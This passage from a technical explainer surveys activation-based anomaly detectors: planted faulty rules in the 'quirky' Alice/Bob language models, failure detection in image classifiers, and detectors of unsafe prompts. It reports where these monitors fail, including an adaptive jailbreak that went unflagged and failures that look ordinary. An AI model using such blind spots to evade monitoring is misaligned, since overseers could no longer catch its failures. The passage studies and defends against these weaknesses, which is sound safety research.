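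Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, warn that detectors of this kind can do arbitrarily badly when the guess is wrong and the two kinds of case overlap. They recommend using the new inputs themselves, without labels, as a second sample. If a share *π* of new inputs are failures and the rest follow p_work, the density of new inputs divided by the density of reference inputs is

p_new(*z*) / p_work(*z*) = (1 − *π*) + *π* × LR(*z*).

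The left side rises exactly when the likelihood ratio does, so ranking inputs by it gives the best possible order, wherever the failures lie. This works without knowing *π*, as long as *π* isn't zero. If 10% of new inputs were failures of the kind in the third row of the table, activations near zero would be 1.9 times as common as expected from the reference set. One such failure would look normal, but a few hundred would produce a visible excess near zero.

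The method needs more data as failures become rarer. It also requires the other new inputs to have the same distribution as the reference set. If users start writing in Swahili, the Swahili conversations will produce a bulge too.

### What must a builder assume about failures nobody has seen?

Often an engineer has no large sample of new inputs and wants to catch the first failure. Learnability theory covers this situation, in which a detector learns from ordinary examples alone. Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that such learning is impossible in some settings and found conditions under which it is possible. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, worked out in more detail which conditions are enough.

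In this setup, the learner sees examples from one distribution, and later inputs come from a mixture of that distribution and another it has never seen. The learner knows only which pairs of distributions are possible. Detection is learnable if, given enough ordinary examples, the learner gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable error rate, whichever pair is real. The theorems concern out-of-distribution inputs, but the definitions don't depend on the inputs being new, so the unseen distribution can be the failing activations. The conditions for learnability then describe where those activations have to lie.

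Garov and Chaudhuri prove that unusualness isn't necessarily good evidence of failure, even if no failing activation coincides with a working one. If the reference examples include activations of 1.1 and 1.2, a new one at 1.15 could be ordinary, or it could belong to a small range of failing activations between them. Any finite sample is compatible with infinitely many such ranges.

If every failure lies more than a known distance *τ* from any activation the network produces when it works, a detector can accept activations within *τ* of a reference example and flag the rest. It will never accept a failure, and its false-alarm rate will fall toward zero as the reference set grows. If the spread of ordinary activations is also limited, the builder can calculate in advance how many examples are needed.

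Detection is also learnable without the gap if the density of either the ordinary or the failing activations is smooth, meaning it can't change faster than some known rate, because pockets then can't be both dense and tiny. It can also help if the ordinary activations fill a convex region, so that anything between two ordinary activations is also ordinary. In two or more dimensions, this helps only if the ordinary activations also have a proper density and don't pile up on thin surfaces. Even then, no number of examples fixed in advance is guaranteed to be enough.

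Garov and Chaudhuri also prove a version of the "no free lunch" theorem from ordinary machine learning. Roughly, no fixed number of examples is enough if there are arbitrarily large sets of points that the possible arrangements could divide into ordinary and foreign in every possible way.

All of these assumptions are partly about the failures, so a builder can't check them on a reference set. Some are doubtful for language models. The false completions about Obama's birthplace overlapped heavily with correct answers, which violates even the weakest condition. The assumption also affects how to build the detector. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) derives the best way to transform a network's features from assumptions about the foreign data, and different assumptions lead to different transformations.

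Garov and Chaudhuri suspect that detectors do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data happen to have convenient properties. Experiments in which the failures are known could test whether failing activations have these properties too.

### Language models with planted faults

Johnston and colleagues ran the most direct experiment of this kind, with the Alice and Bob models. They fine-tuned two language models, Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, separately on each set of questions. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* gives the faulty rules the models learned for Bob. On addition questions, Bob accepts a sum if it equals the true total with the first digit raised by one, so he accepts 24 + 31 = 65. He places a city in the northern hemisphere if its longitude is positive, which is right for Tokyo and wrong for New York. He counts a product review as favourable if it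 contains any of 2,000 positive words.

The detectors learned from the easiest quarter of the questions, with four Alice-like names. The test used the hardest quarter, with twelve Alice-like and twelve Bob-like names, all new to the detectors. The AUROC is the chance that a hard Bob question gets a higher anomaly score than a hard Alice question.

Johnston and colleagues also tried detectors that read something other than raw activations. *Attribution* features estimate how much replacing the activity of the model's components with an average would change its yes-or-no answer. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to describe each activation as a short list of active features, let them count features that had never been active on trusted questions. Two detectors needed no reference activations. One was a classifier trained to recognise common misconceptions, and the other measured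 how much the answer changed when they rephrased the question. The table gives average AUROCs over the question sets.

| Detector | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Autoencoder, count of new features | not tested | 0.737 |
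| Normalizing flow, density | not tested | 0.581 |
| Misconception classifier | 0.642 | not tested |
| Rephrasing | 0.506 | not tested |
| Activations, score using the whole test batch | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The last row is a version of SPECTRE's score that whitens the test activations with the covariance of the trusted ones. It uses unlabelled new data much as Scott and Blanchard recommend, and it did best on both models. EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, an earlier account from the group behind the experiment, suggests that we can expect this result when a system has only a few ways of going wrong, because a batch will then contain many examples of each. Bob has only one way of going wrong. If every failure were of a different kind, the batch would probably help less.

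These averages hide large differences between tasks, so the next table averages over the detectors instead. An asterisk marks a task where the model never properly learned Bob's rule.

| Task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Modular addition | 0.878* | 0.890 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
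| Hemispheres | 0.804 | 0.524* |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.529* |
| Product reviews | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415* |

On arithmetic, the best detector for each task and model scored at least 0.999 in nine of the ten cases and 0.976 in the tenth. Someone building a detector couldn't rely on getting these scores, because choosing the best detector and layer requires knowing which test questions are Bob's. The average scores are still high, perhaps because arithmetic questions differ from one another in little besides the numbers, but Johnston and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

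For Llama on the other five tasks, every average is close to chance. On three of them, the model doesn't use the faulty method, so the detectors had no faulty method to find. On the other two, city populations and product reviews, Llama did learn to answer by Bob's rule, and the detectors mostly missed it. Mistral, by contrast, had not learned to behave differently for Bob on modular addition, yet the detectors separated his questions from Alice's very well. They must have been reacting to something other than the fault, most likely a trace of which group of names was in the prompt.

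Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, and Johnston and colleagues scored those questions separately.

| Detector | Mistral, rule right | Mistral, rule wrong | Llama, rule right | Llama, rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.828 | 0.790 | 0.750 | 0.712 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.841 | 0.807 | 0.763 | 0.768 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.844 | 0.840 | 0.747 | 0.718 |
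| Whole-batch score | 0.926 | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.766 |

Of the 18 combinations of model and detector that scored questions one at a time, 16 did slightly better on questions where the rule gave the right answer, so the detectors weren't picking up wrong answers. This is encouraging for catching a bad method before it does any damage, because checking outputs would reveal nothing wrong on those questions. But the same alarms are false if the goal is to know which answers to distrust. The results would fit equally well if the detectors were responding to the kind of character in the prompt rather than the rule the model was applying. The experiment can't fully distinguish these explanations because it ties the rule to the character.

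The choice of activation detector made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those of the count of new autoencoder features. Where one activation detector failed, the others generally failed too. The correlation with an attribution detector was only 0.60, and attribution sometimes did modestly better than chance where activation detectors did not. But EleutherAI concluded that the attribution methods did not consistently beat activation detectors, and combining the two didn't help.

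The earlier study, which used only the names Alice and Bob, averaged about 0.95 with features derived from activations. Johnston and colleagues expect their own detectors to be weak in general and warn that performance on real tasks could fall to chance.

### Do the scores predict a classifier's mistakes?

Planted faults are artificial, but image classifiers also make mistakes of their own, which anyone with the correct labels can count. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) noted that researchers in several areas claim to detect a classifier's failures. Some estimate the network's uncertainty, some train a separate score, and some check whether the input resembles the training data. These had become largely separate fields, each with its own tests, so it was hard to tell whose scores found failures best.

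Guérin and colleagues defined the shared goal in terms of a network's scope, which is the set of inputs it gets right. A perfect monitor raises an alarm on every input outside that set, so the target depends on the network. Two classifiers trained on the same photographs have the same unfamiliar images but make different mistakes, so they need different monitors. A detector that perfectly identified where every image came from would raise the same alarms for both.

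*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, 2022) found that methods that got better at detecting unfamiliar images did not necessarily get better at detecting mistakes on familiar ones. None of the scores it compared consistently beat the simplest baseline, the probability the network assigns to its own answer.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested this on a larger scale, with 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same image network that differed in how they had been trained. One detector, GRAM, checks whether products of activation values stay in the range seen during training. It separated foreign images from familiar ones almost equally well whether the network had labelled the familiar ones correctly (AUROC 0.8967) or incorrectly (0.8966). But its AUROC for separating the correctly labelled familiar images from the mislabelled ones was 0.5003, which is about chance.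 So a good detector of unfamiliar images can be no better than chance at detecting mistakes on familiar ones. The network's confidence in its answer, by contrast, was highly sensitive to whether the answer was correct.

Averaged over the detectors, detection of foreign images improved with network accuracy up to a point, then got worse as accuracy rose further.

*Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) separates three quantities that people tend to call uncertainty: how likely the classifier is to be wrong, how unfamiliar the input is, and whether the detector's verdict would stay the same with a new sample of reference examples. The ranking of the scores almost exactly reversed when they were used to predict the classifier's mistakes instead of the stability of the verdict. A score could be worse than chance at one task and good at the other.

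One response is to use two scores, one for whether the input is foreign and one for whether the answer is likely to be right, each with its own threshold. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) evaluates such pairs. The system accepts an answer only if both scores pass. The two scores may use the same formula or different ones.

### Where rarity does track failure

A rarity detector works only if the failing activations are far from the working ones in the layer it reads. EleutherAI measured this for Alice and Bob by dividing the squared distance between the two groups' average activations by the total variance. This ratio explained the Mahalanobis detector's performance very well. In Johnston and colleagues' data, no detector did well when the ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

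A large difference in behaviour doesn't guarantee a large ratio. The difference between the model's outputs for the two characters explained only about 9% of the variation in the difference between its activations. Llama followed Bob's rules less strongly than Mistral did, which may account for some of the missed faults, but EleutherAI still described Llama's behaviour as "unambiguously quirky". Detection also depends on the network. In a side experiment on images subtly altered to fool a classifier, a Mahalanobis detector scored about 0.8 on a standard classifier but did no better than chance on one trained to resist such attacks.

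The fault also has to stand out from other causes of unusual activations. When EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations for the population questions at layer 16, the direction of greatest variance separated Bob from Alice, and the next one separated the easy trusted questions from the hard test ones. The detector did well because the fault shifted activations more than the difficulty did. If difficulty had caused the larger shift, Alice's hard questions could have triggered nearly as many alarms as Bob's. A builder can limit shifts like the one from difficulty by collecting reference examples that cover more of the inputs the network handles correctly.

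Often an engineer only wants to avoid relying on a network where it tends to be wrong. Rarity is then useful if the network performs badly on unfamiliar inputs. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) describes a network that reads EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Its accuracy fell almost to chance on unfamiliar recordings, so flagging them with a novelty score prevented many mistakes. Among familiar recordings, the score was a poor guide to which answers were wrong, and the network's own confidence was a much better one.

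How much this helps depends on how steeply accuracy drops. Suppose that one in ten of the images given to the classifier from the first section, which mislabelled 6.3% of ordinary images, has been brightened, and that a detector flags all of the brightened images and no others. If they were brightened by a factor of four, 62% of the alarms are on mistakes, and the alarms cover about half of all the mistakes the network makes. At a factor of two, only 20% of the alarms are on mistakes, and they cover about a quarter of the total.

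Failures also need to be common enough. If a share *π* of cases are failures, the probability that a particular one is a failure is

P(failure | *z*) = 1 / (1 + (1 − *π*) / (*π* × LR(*z*))).

In the earlier example, the activation is a single number and failures are spread evenly between −10 and 10, the situation that suits a rarity detector best. An activation of 3 is 11 times as probable when the network fails as when it works normally. If 1% of cases are failures, a case with an activation of 3 has only about a 10% chance of being one. An activation of 4 is 374 times as probable under failure, which raises the chance to 79%. But if the network fails once in 10,000 cases, a case with an activation of 4 is a failure less than 4% of the time, and an engineer who investigates every such case will find about 27 normal ones for each failure.

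## How do the detectors treat harmless inputs that are new?

An engineer may have to investigate more than 27 normal cases for each failure, because that figure assumes that normal cases keep resembling the reference set. In practice, people bring a chatbot new topics, formats and languages, and factories change their lighting. A detector of rarity may then raise an alarm on most of the new inputs even if the network handles them correctly, as the Mahalanobis detector did on the harmless Swahili conversations. Chen and colleagues looked for the same problem in six language models, using two kinds of harmless text that were new to their detectors.

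### Six models and 206,000 safe examples

The six are chat models with 1.5 billion to 26 billion parameters. For each model, Chen and colleagues drew about 206,000 safe examples from sources such as mathematics problems, programming exercises and everyday instructions, and included attacks that the model had correctly refused. They recorded the activation at the last token of the model's reply, so a score can reflect the answer as well as the request. They fitted the detectors to 80% of these examples and kept the rest for testing. The unsafe test examples, about 314,000 per model, were requests for harmful content, hateful language, and prompts from eight methods of attacking a model's safeguards.

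The Mahalanobis distance and the Gaussian mixture use the activations directly. Two other detectors first pass each activation through a sparse autoencoder, which represents it with 16,384 features, usually with only around 100 active. Chen and colleagues argue that similar safe inputs mostly activate the same few features, so a detector can ignore the rest and avoid the difficulty of estimating densities in thousands of dimensions.

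The simpler of their two methods, which I'll call sparse distance, groups the safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters and keeps only the 25 to 400 features that are active most often. It scores a new input by adding up how far each kept feature is from its average in the nearest cluster. The other method, sparse reconstruction, learns which features each cluster needs and rebuilds the activation from those alone. Its score is the reconstruction error, which should be small for inputs like the cluster's safe examples. For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained a supervised probe, a linear classifier that learns from labelled safe and unsafe examples. The table gives each detector's AUROC, averaged over the three kinds of unsafe example.

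| Detector | Qwen2 1.5B | Ministral 8B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | GPT-oss 20B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.913 | 0.914 | 0.843 | 0.901 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.780 | 0.881 | 0.906 | 0.942 | 0.925 | 0.861 |
| Sparse distance | 0.762 | 0.914 | 0.937 | 0.915 | 0.900 | 0.856 |
| Sparse reconstruction | 0.794 | 0.896 | 0.912 | 0.917 | 0.919 | 0.904 |
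| Supervised probe | 0.982 | 0.993 | 0.972 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.983 |

Averaged over the five larger models, the four detectors that learn only from safe examples had similar AUROCs, between 0.893 and 0.909. The probe's advantage over them was modest in AUROC but large when the threshold was set for a 5% false-positive rate. At that rate, the Mahalanobis distance caught between 26% and 64% of the unsafe examples, depending on the model, and the probe caught between 88% and 96%.

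Chen and colleagues also needed labelled unsafe examples to tune the detectors, because they chose settings such as the number of clusters by comparing AUROCs. On Ministral, sparse distance reached an AUROC of 0.914 with 50 clusters but only 0.767 with 25 and 0.768 with 100. A builder who had only safe examples would have had no obvious reason to pick 50.

### Two new kinds of harmless text

In this first test, the harmless examples came from the same sources as the reference set. Chen and colleagues then added harmless inputs from two new sources. One was HellaSwag, which has 10,042 questions in which a model picks the most plausible ending for a short passage, and the other was 43,835 conversations in which people ask an assistant for help. The next table shows how sparse distance performed with these inputs included among the harmless examples, before and after an adjustment that used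 a small number of labels. The last two columns give the share of the new harmless inputs flagged at a threshold that flags 5% of the familiar harmless examples.

| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | New harmless inputs flagged before | New harmless inputs flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.265 | 0.986 | 92.0% | 0.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.522 | 0.973 | 73.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.712 | 0.978 | 15.5% | 1.5% |
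| Qwen3 8B | 0.386 | 0.985 | 83.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.750 | 0.969 | 12.3% | 4.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.454 | 0.962 | 62.2% | 2.6% |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that harmless inputs tend to get higher anomaly scores than unsafe ones. On Qwen2, a randomly chosen harmless input scored higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one about 73% of the time. Sparse distance had an AUROC below 0.5 on three of the six models, and sparse reconstruction did on all six, with values between 0.308 and 0.476.

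These figures are computed against a mix of familiar and new harmless inputs. The AUROC against a mixed group is the average of the AUROCs against its parts, weighted by their sizes. If a detector scored 0.9 against familiar inputs and 0.1 against an equal number of new ones, its overall AUROC would be 0.5, the same as random guessing, even though it does much worse than guessing on the new inputs.

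The new inputs don't seem to explain the whole drop. At the threshold that flags 5% of familiar safe examples, sparse distance caught between 0% and 29.5% of the unsafe examples in this test, compared with 26% to 68% in the first one. Adding harmless inputs cannot change the share caught, because neither the threshold nor the scores of the unsafe examples depend on them. A likely reason for the lower share is that the earlier figures average the three kinds of unsafe example equally, while this test pools them, so the most numerous kind counts the most.

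The false-positive rates are better evidence about the new inputs because they don't depend on unsafe examples. A threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate produced rates between 12% and 92% on harmless text from other sources. The rate varied widely between models, and a builder could not have predicted it from the reference set. Chen and colleagues did not include the Mahalanobis distance in this test, but the Swahili conversations show that it has the same weakness.

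### What the labels added

To adjust the scores, Chen and colleagues labelled 1% of the unsafe examples, or about 3,100, and 1% of the new harmless ones, or about 540. They also used half of the familiar safe examples. They then replaced each score *s* with

new score = *a* × *s* + *b*,

where each cluster has its own *a* and *b*, which they fitted to make unsafe examples score high and harmless ones score low. In clusters with few labels, the fit stays close to a single pair of values estimated from all the labelled data. Using one positive *a* and one *b* everywhere would achieve nothing, because it would leave the order of the scores unchanged, and AUROC depends only on the order.

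Suppose harmless requests for help mostly land in one cluster, where they score around 50, and unsafe prompts mostly land in another, where they score around 20. A threshold of 30 flags the harmless requests and misses the unsafe prompts. Subtracting 40 from every score in the harmless cluster lowers the harmless requests to around 10, below the unsafe prompts. The clusters in the experiment suited this kind of correction because unsafe and new harmless examples were concentrated in different clusters. Between two and nine clusters held half of all the unsafe examples, and between one and three held half of the new harmless ones. These two sets of clusters did not overlap on any model.

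After the adjustment, the two sparse methods had AUROCs between 0.962 and 0.990. Sparse reconstruction did better on every model than a supervised classifier, which scored between 0.953 and 0.981 on the same test. About ten labelled examples of each kind were enough to raise the AUROC of sparse distance to between 0.730 and 0.892. Clusters fitted only to safe data therefore seem to be a good starting point for an engineer who has few labelled examples of a new attack.

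The labels showed which unusual regions contain harmful inputs and which contain harmless ones, information that the distances did not provide. Every model also had clusters in which unsafe examples lay closer to the centre than safe ones. The fit can give such a cluster a negative *a*, so that a smaller distance counts as more suspicious, which a detector based on rarity alone would not do.

The test of the adjusted detector used the same two harmless sources that had supplied the labels. It shows that a builder can teach a detector to accept a new domain once someone has recognised the domain and labelled part of it, as Feng and colleagues did with 20 Swahili conversations. It provides little evidence about how the detector would treat a third, unlabelled domain. Careful curation would not have prevented the false alarms, because they came from safe inputs outside the reference set.

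Chen and colleagues warn that operators may respond to such false alarms by raising the threshold, which would make the detector miss more unsafe inputs. They explicitly do not recommend replacing supervised safety systems with detectors of this kind.

### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

Detectors handle some new harmless inputs without trouble. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tests a detector called LatentBiopsy on harmless prompts that sound aggressive, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The detector needs only 200 safe prompts.

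1. Record the activation at the last token of each safe prompt.
2. Find the direction along which these activations vary the most, and use it as the reference direction.
3. Measure the angle between each activation and the reference direction, and fit a bell curve to the 200 angles.
4. Score a new prompt by how improbable its angle is under that curve.

Unusually small and unusually large angles therefore count as equally anomalous. Llorente-Saguer tried this on two families of small Qwen models, with 0.8 billion and 0.5 billion parameters. Each family had a base model, a chat model and an altered chat model that could no longer refuse requests. The test prompts were 520 harmful requests, 520 ordinary instructions and 250 of the aggressive-sounding prompts.

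The detector separated harmful requests from ordinary instructions with AUROCs between 0.937 and 0.964. It separated harmful requests from the aggressive-sounding prompts with an AUROC of 1.000 on all six models.

| Base model | Ordinary instructions | Aggressive-sounding but harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 67° | 63° | 104° |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 104° | 104° | 78° |

In both models, the harmless prompts lie close to the ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones lie about 2.4 standard deviations away. In Qwen2.5 the harmful prompts are closer to the reference direction than ordinary instructions are, while in the other model they are farther from it. A detector that treated distance from the reference direction as suspicious would have worked on the other model family but given Qwen2.5's harmful prompts its lowest scores. LatentBiopsy avoids this by flagging angles that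 are either unusually small or unusually large.

This is the best evidence in this section that rarity can separate harmful inputs from harmless ones that share their vocabulary, but it has limitations, most of which Llorente-Saguer raises. The angles of the harmful prompts varied by only about 2° to 3°, compared with 10° to 16° for ordinary instructions. Llorente-Saguer suggests that the harmful prompts, which all came from one benchmark, may share a narrow sentence template. If so, the detector could be reacting to the template and might miss harmful requests worded differently. All six models came from one developer. Llorente-Saguer picked the layer by its AUROC on the harmful test prompts, although the choice of layer changed the AUROC by less than 0.08.

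The aggressive-sounding prompts may also be new only in a limited sense. They contain alarming words but are short English requests, like many ordinary instructions. Chen and colleagues' harmless inputs differed from the reference set in source and format, and the Swahili conversations differed in language. LatentBiopsy might do much worse on such inputs.

In the larger model family, the detector's AUROC was 0.950 for the chat model, which can refuse harmful requests, and 0.952 for the altered version, which cannot. The detector worked about equally well on both, so it was detecting harmful requests rather than failing computations.

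### New photographs and new lighting

Image classifiers provide a milder test. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) looks for adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong label. It compares the activations of a batch of new images with those of a clean set, for example 50 new images with 100 clean ones, using two statistics. The first compares how spread out the activations are in each group. The second measures how the activations respond when random noise is added to each image, because adversarial images often lie close to the boundary between two labels, so small changes affect their activations strongly. To set the threshold, the method shuffles the images between the two groups many times and records how large a difference arises by chance.

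Zhou and colleagues ran both statistics on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They used CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of photographs in the same ten classes, as the harmless change. The spread statistic flagged 9.75% of the harmless batches and the noise statistic flagged 7.77%, somewhat more than the 5% such a test normally allows. Both flagged every adversarial batch. With thresholds raised to flag only 1% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches, the spread statistic still flagged 99.93% of the adversarial batches and the noise statistic flagged 99.57%.

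So a detector can tolerate a mild harmless change and still catch a serious attack. It helped that Zhou and colleagues designed both statistics around known effects of adversarial images, whereas a Mahalanobis distance responds to a shift in any direction. Their task was also easier because all 50 images in each adversarial batch were altered, which let the test combine evidence across them. Choosing the stricter threshold required harmless batches from the new collection, much as Chen and colleagues needed harmless examples from the new domains. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the test checks whether two sets of images have the same distribution, not whether anyone has attacked them. A larger harmless change that altered the spread of the activations could also trigger it.

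A change in lighting or camera position can make a good detector unreliable. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (Efe and Temizel, 2026) studies software that inspects photographs of products for missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. The faults are in the products rather than in a network, but these detectors also infer faults from unusualness, since they score a photograph at least partly by how much it differs from photographs of good products.

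Their test images showed breakfast boxes, juice bottles, boxes of pushpins, bags of screws and cable connectors. They left each image as it was, darkened it by 20%, 40% or 60%, or shrank its contents by 5%, 10% or 15%, choosing among these seven options at random. None of the changes adds or removes a part, so a good product remains good. The table gives AUROCs as percentages, and its last two columns split the total loss into two parts.

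| Detector | Original images | Mixed conditions | Loss | Part within one condition | Part from mixing conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 97.7 | 68.1 | 29.6 | 22.7 | 6.9 |
| SALAD | 96.4 | 62.3 | 34.1 | 10.8 | 23.3 |
| LogSAD | 89.2 | 73.9 | 15.3 | 11.7 | 3.6 |
| PatchCore | 75.4 | 65.7 | 9.7 | 7.1 | 2.6 |

The two detectors that did best on the original images declined the most. At the strongest settings, they scored most photographs of good products higher than they had scored the typical faulty product under the original lighting.

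SALAD still ranked faulty products above good ones fairly well when all the photographs were equally dark, but darkening raised the scores of both. A factory that measured the light and set a separate threshold for each condition could recover at most 23.3 of SALAD's 34.1 lost points. This would do little for CSAD, which had mostly lost the ability to tell good products from faulty ones in darkened or shrunken photographs.

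Efe and Temizel also trained a classifier on photographs of good products and on copies that an image-editing model had altered to contain faults. It scores a photograph without measuring its distance from normal ones. On the original images it did worse than CSAD and SALAD, with an AUROC of 93.2%, but its AUROC fell only to 92.5% under the mixed conditions, even though its training included no darkening or shrinking. This suggests that a detector can learn from examples of faults which differences to ignore, but the researchers couldn't say exactly why their classifier was more robust. They also simulated the changes on a computer, so they did not test the noise and uneven shadows that real dim light adds.

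### How many alarms are real?

The researchers assembled the groups of examples in these experiments. Bad cases are usually much rarer in actual use, so a smaller share of the alarms is correct.

In Chen and colleagues' first test, the Mahalanobis distance achieved its best detection rate, 64%, on Gemma 4 26B at a false-positive rate of 5%. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations, of which one in 10,000 is bad.

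| | Bad conversations | Harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 64 | 49,995 |
| No alarm | 36 | 949,905 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

Of the 50,059 alarms, 64 are real, or about one in 780. Even a detector that caught all 100 bad conversations would still raise 49,995 false alarms, so about one alarm in 500 would be real. The supervised probe has the same problem at this threshold, so this is not an argument against detectors of rarity in particular.

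A much lower false-positive rate would help. For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the detector would have to flag no more than about one in 15,600 harmless conversations. A test on a few thousand safe conversations, such as the 2,160 that Feng and colleagues used, is too small to confirm a rate that low.

The 64% may be optimistic, because attackers can adapt. Chen and colleagues attacked Llama 3 8B with a method that keeps changing a prompt until the model stops refusing. It succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests, and sparse distance flagged none of them, even though the attack was not designed to lower the anomaly score.

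Judging inputs in batches doesn't remove the difficulty either. When one image in ten was adversarial, Zhou and colleagues' method flagged 65% of batches of 50 images and 96% of batches of 1,000. When only one in 100 was adversarial, it flagged 6.7% of batches of 1,000, hardly more than its intended false-alarm rate of 5%.

Detectors with many false alarms can still be useful as filters. In the example, an alarm makes a conversation about 13 times as likely to be bad. An operator could send only the flagged 5% of conversations, which include 64 of the 100 bad ones, to a slower and more accurate check. That check's workload stays this small only if the harmless conversations stay familiar. Suppose that a tenth of them come from a new domain and that the detector flags 62% of those, as sparse distance did on Gemma before the adjustment. False alarms then rise to about 107,000, only about one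 alarm in 1,670 is real, and the slower check has to process more than twice as many conversations.

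## How do the detectors treat failures whose activations look ordinary?

A slower check that runs only on flagged conversations can't catch failures the detector misses. Detectors miss some failures because the activations look ordinary, which can happen in at least three ways without anyone intending it. The network may never have learned the feature that would make the failure stand out. The reference set may already contain similar failures, which then count as normal. Or training may have made the failure a regular part of the network's behaviour, as when a chatbot flatters its users. Someone can also hide a failure by making its activations look ordinary.

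If the activations lack any feature that distinguishes the failure, no detector that reads them can find it. If the failure is common, the activations may contain plenty of evidence of it, but a rarity score still won't pick it out. Training a classifier on labelled failures helps to tell these cases apart, because the classifier can use evidence that a rarity score ignores.

### Features the network never learned

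The clearest example is the classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks from the first section. Li and colleagues found that a Mahalanobis detector could barely tell dogs from photographs of those three classes (an AUROC of 0.537). The classifier labelled about 95% of the test photographs from its own classes correctly, but it got every dog wrong because it had no label for dogs. A network can tell cats from airplanes and trucks by features such as fur and legs, which dogs also have.

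Checking the network's confidence wouldn't help with these dogs. The network calculates its answer from the last hidden layer, so a dog with the same activation there as some cat gets the label "cat" with the same confidence as the cat. Larger networks have this problem too. Li and colleagues tested confidence scores on 14 networks trained on ImageNet. Thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of foreign images on average.

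Li and colleagues also tried to measure how much of a detector's error comes from missing features and how much from using the available features badly. For four ImageNet networks and three collections of foreign images, they trained a linear classifier on activations from both familiar and foreign images, then tested it on images it had not seen. Real detectors lack this advantage because their builders don't have examples of the foreign images beforehand. Even so, the classifier could not cleanly separate the harder foreign images from the familiar ones. Li and colleagues treat the remaining error as irreducible for any method that reads these activations.

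That is a little too strong. A linear classifier divides the space with a flat boundary, while the Mahalanobis distance uses a curved one. If foreign activations surrounded the familiar ones, the distance would separate the two groups well and a linear classifier would not. The estimate also covers only the layer just before the output. Dogs and cats differ in their pixels, so an earlier layer may still contain the difference.

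Larger networks learn more features, but this supposedly irreducible error shrinks slowly. For the largest network tested, which was trained on an internet-scale collection of images, the error was still above 5% on ImageNet-OOD, a collection chosen to be hard to tell from ImageNet.

The rest of the error came largely from unhelpful directions. For the two vision transformers among the four networks, keeping only the most revealing directions closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the trained classifier. But for one transformer, keeping the 32 directions that worked best on ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at spotting photographs of textures and of wild species. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which is meant to discount unhelpful directions using familiar images alone, made little difference or worsened detection on the transformers.

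Li and colleagues tried two ways of teaching a network the missing feature. First, they trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, plus a third class for anything else, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the third class but often failed to put hamsters and mice there. Second, they trained a network to be unsure about a large collection of outside images. Detection improved on most kinds of foreign image, but accuracy fell by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered conditions. A developer who used this method would detect some additional failures, but the network would give fewer correct answers on the harmless new inputs described in the previous section.

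The language model's false answer that Obama was born in Chicago may be a similar case, since the methods Cheang and colleagues tried had trouble telling such errors from correct answers.

### Failures already in the reference set

A builder who records a network's activations during ordinary use will probably record some failures too. Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, describe such a set as a mixture. If a share *e* of the examples are failures, a density detector learns

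p_ref(*z*) = (1 − *e*) p_work(*z*) + *e* p_fail(*z*)

instead of p_work(*z*). Researchers who study this problem usually consider shares of up to 20%. Patra and Ben Taieb cite an analysis of 57 benchmark datasets in which the median share of anomalies was 5%.

For the Mahalanobis distance, one can work out exactly how much the failures hide themselves. Suppose that working activations have mean *m* and covariance Σ, and that failing ones have the same covariance but a mean shifted by a vector *D*. Measured against a clean reference set, the centre of the failures has a squared distance of

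*q* = *D*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *D*.

If failures make up a share *e* of the reference set, their centre is only (1 − *e*)*D* from the overall mean and the covariance becomes Σ + *e*(1 − *e*)*DD*ᵀ, as with the planted examples behind a spectral signature.

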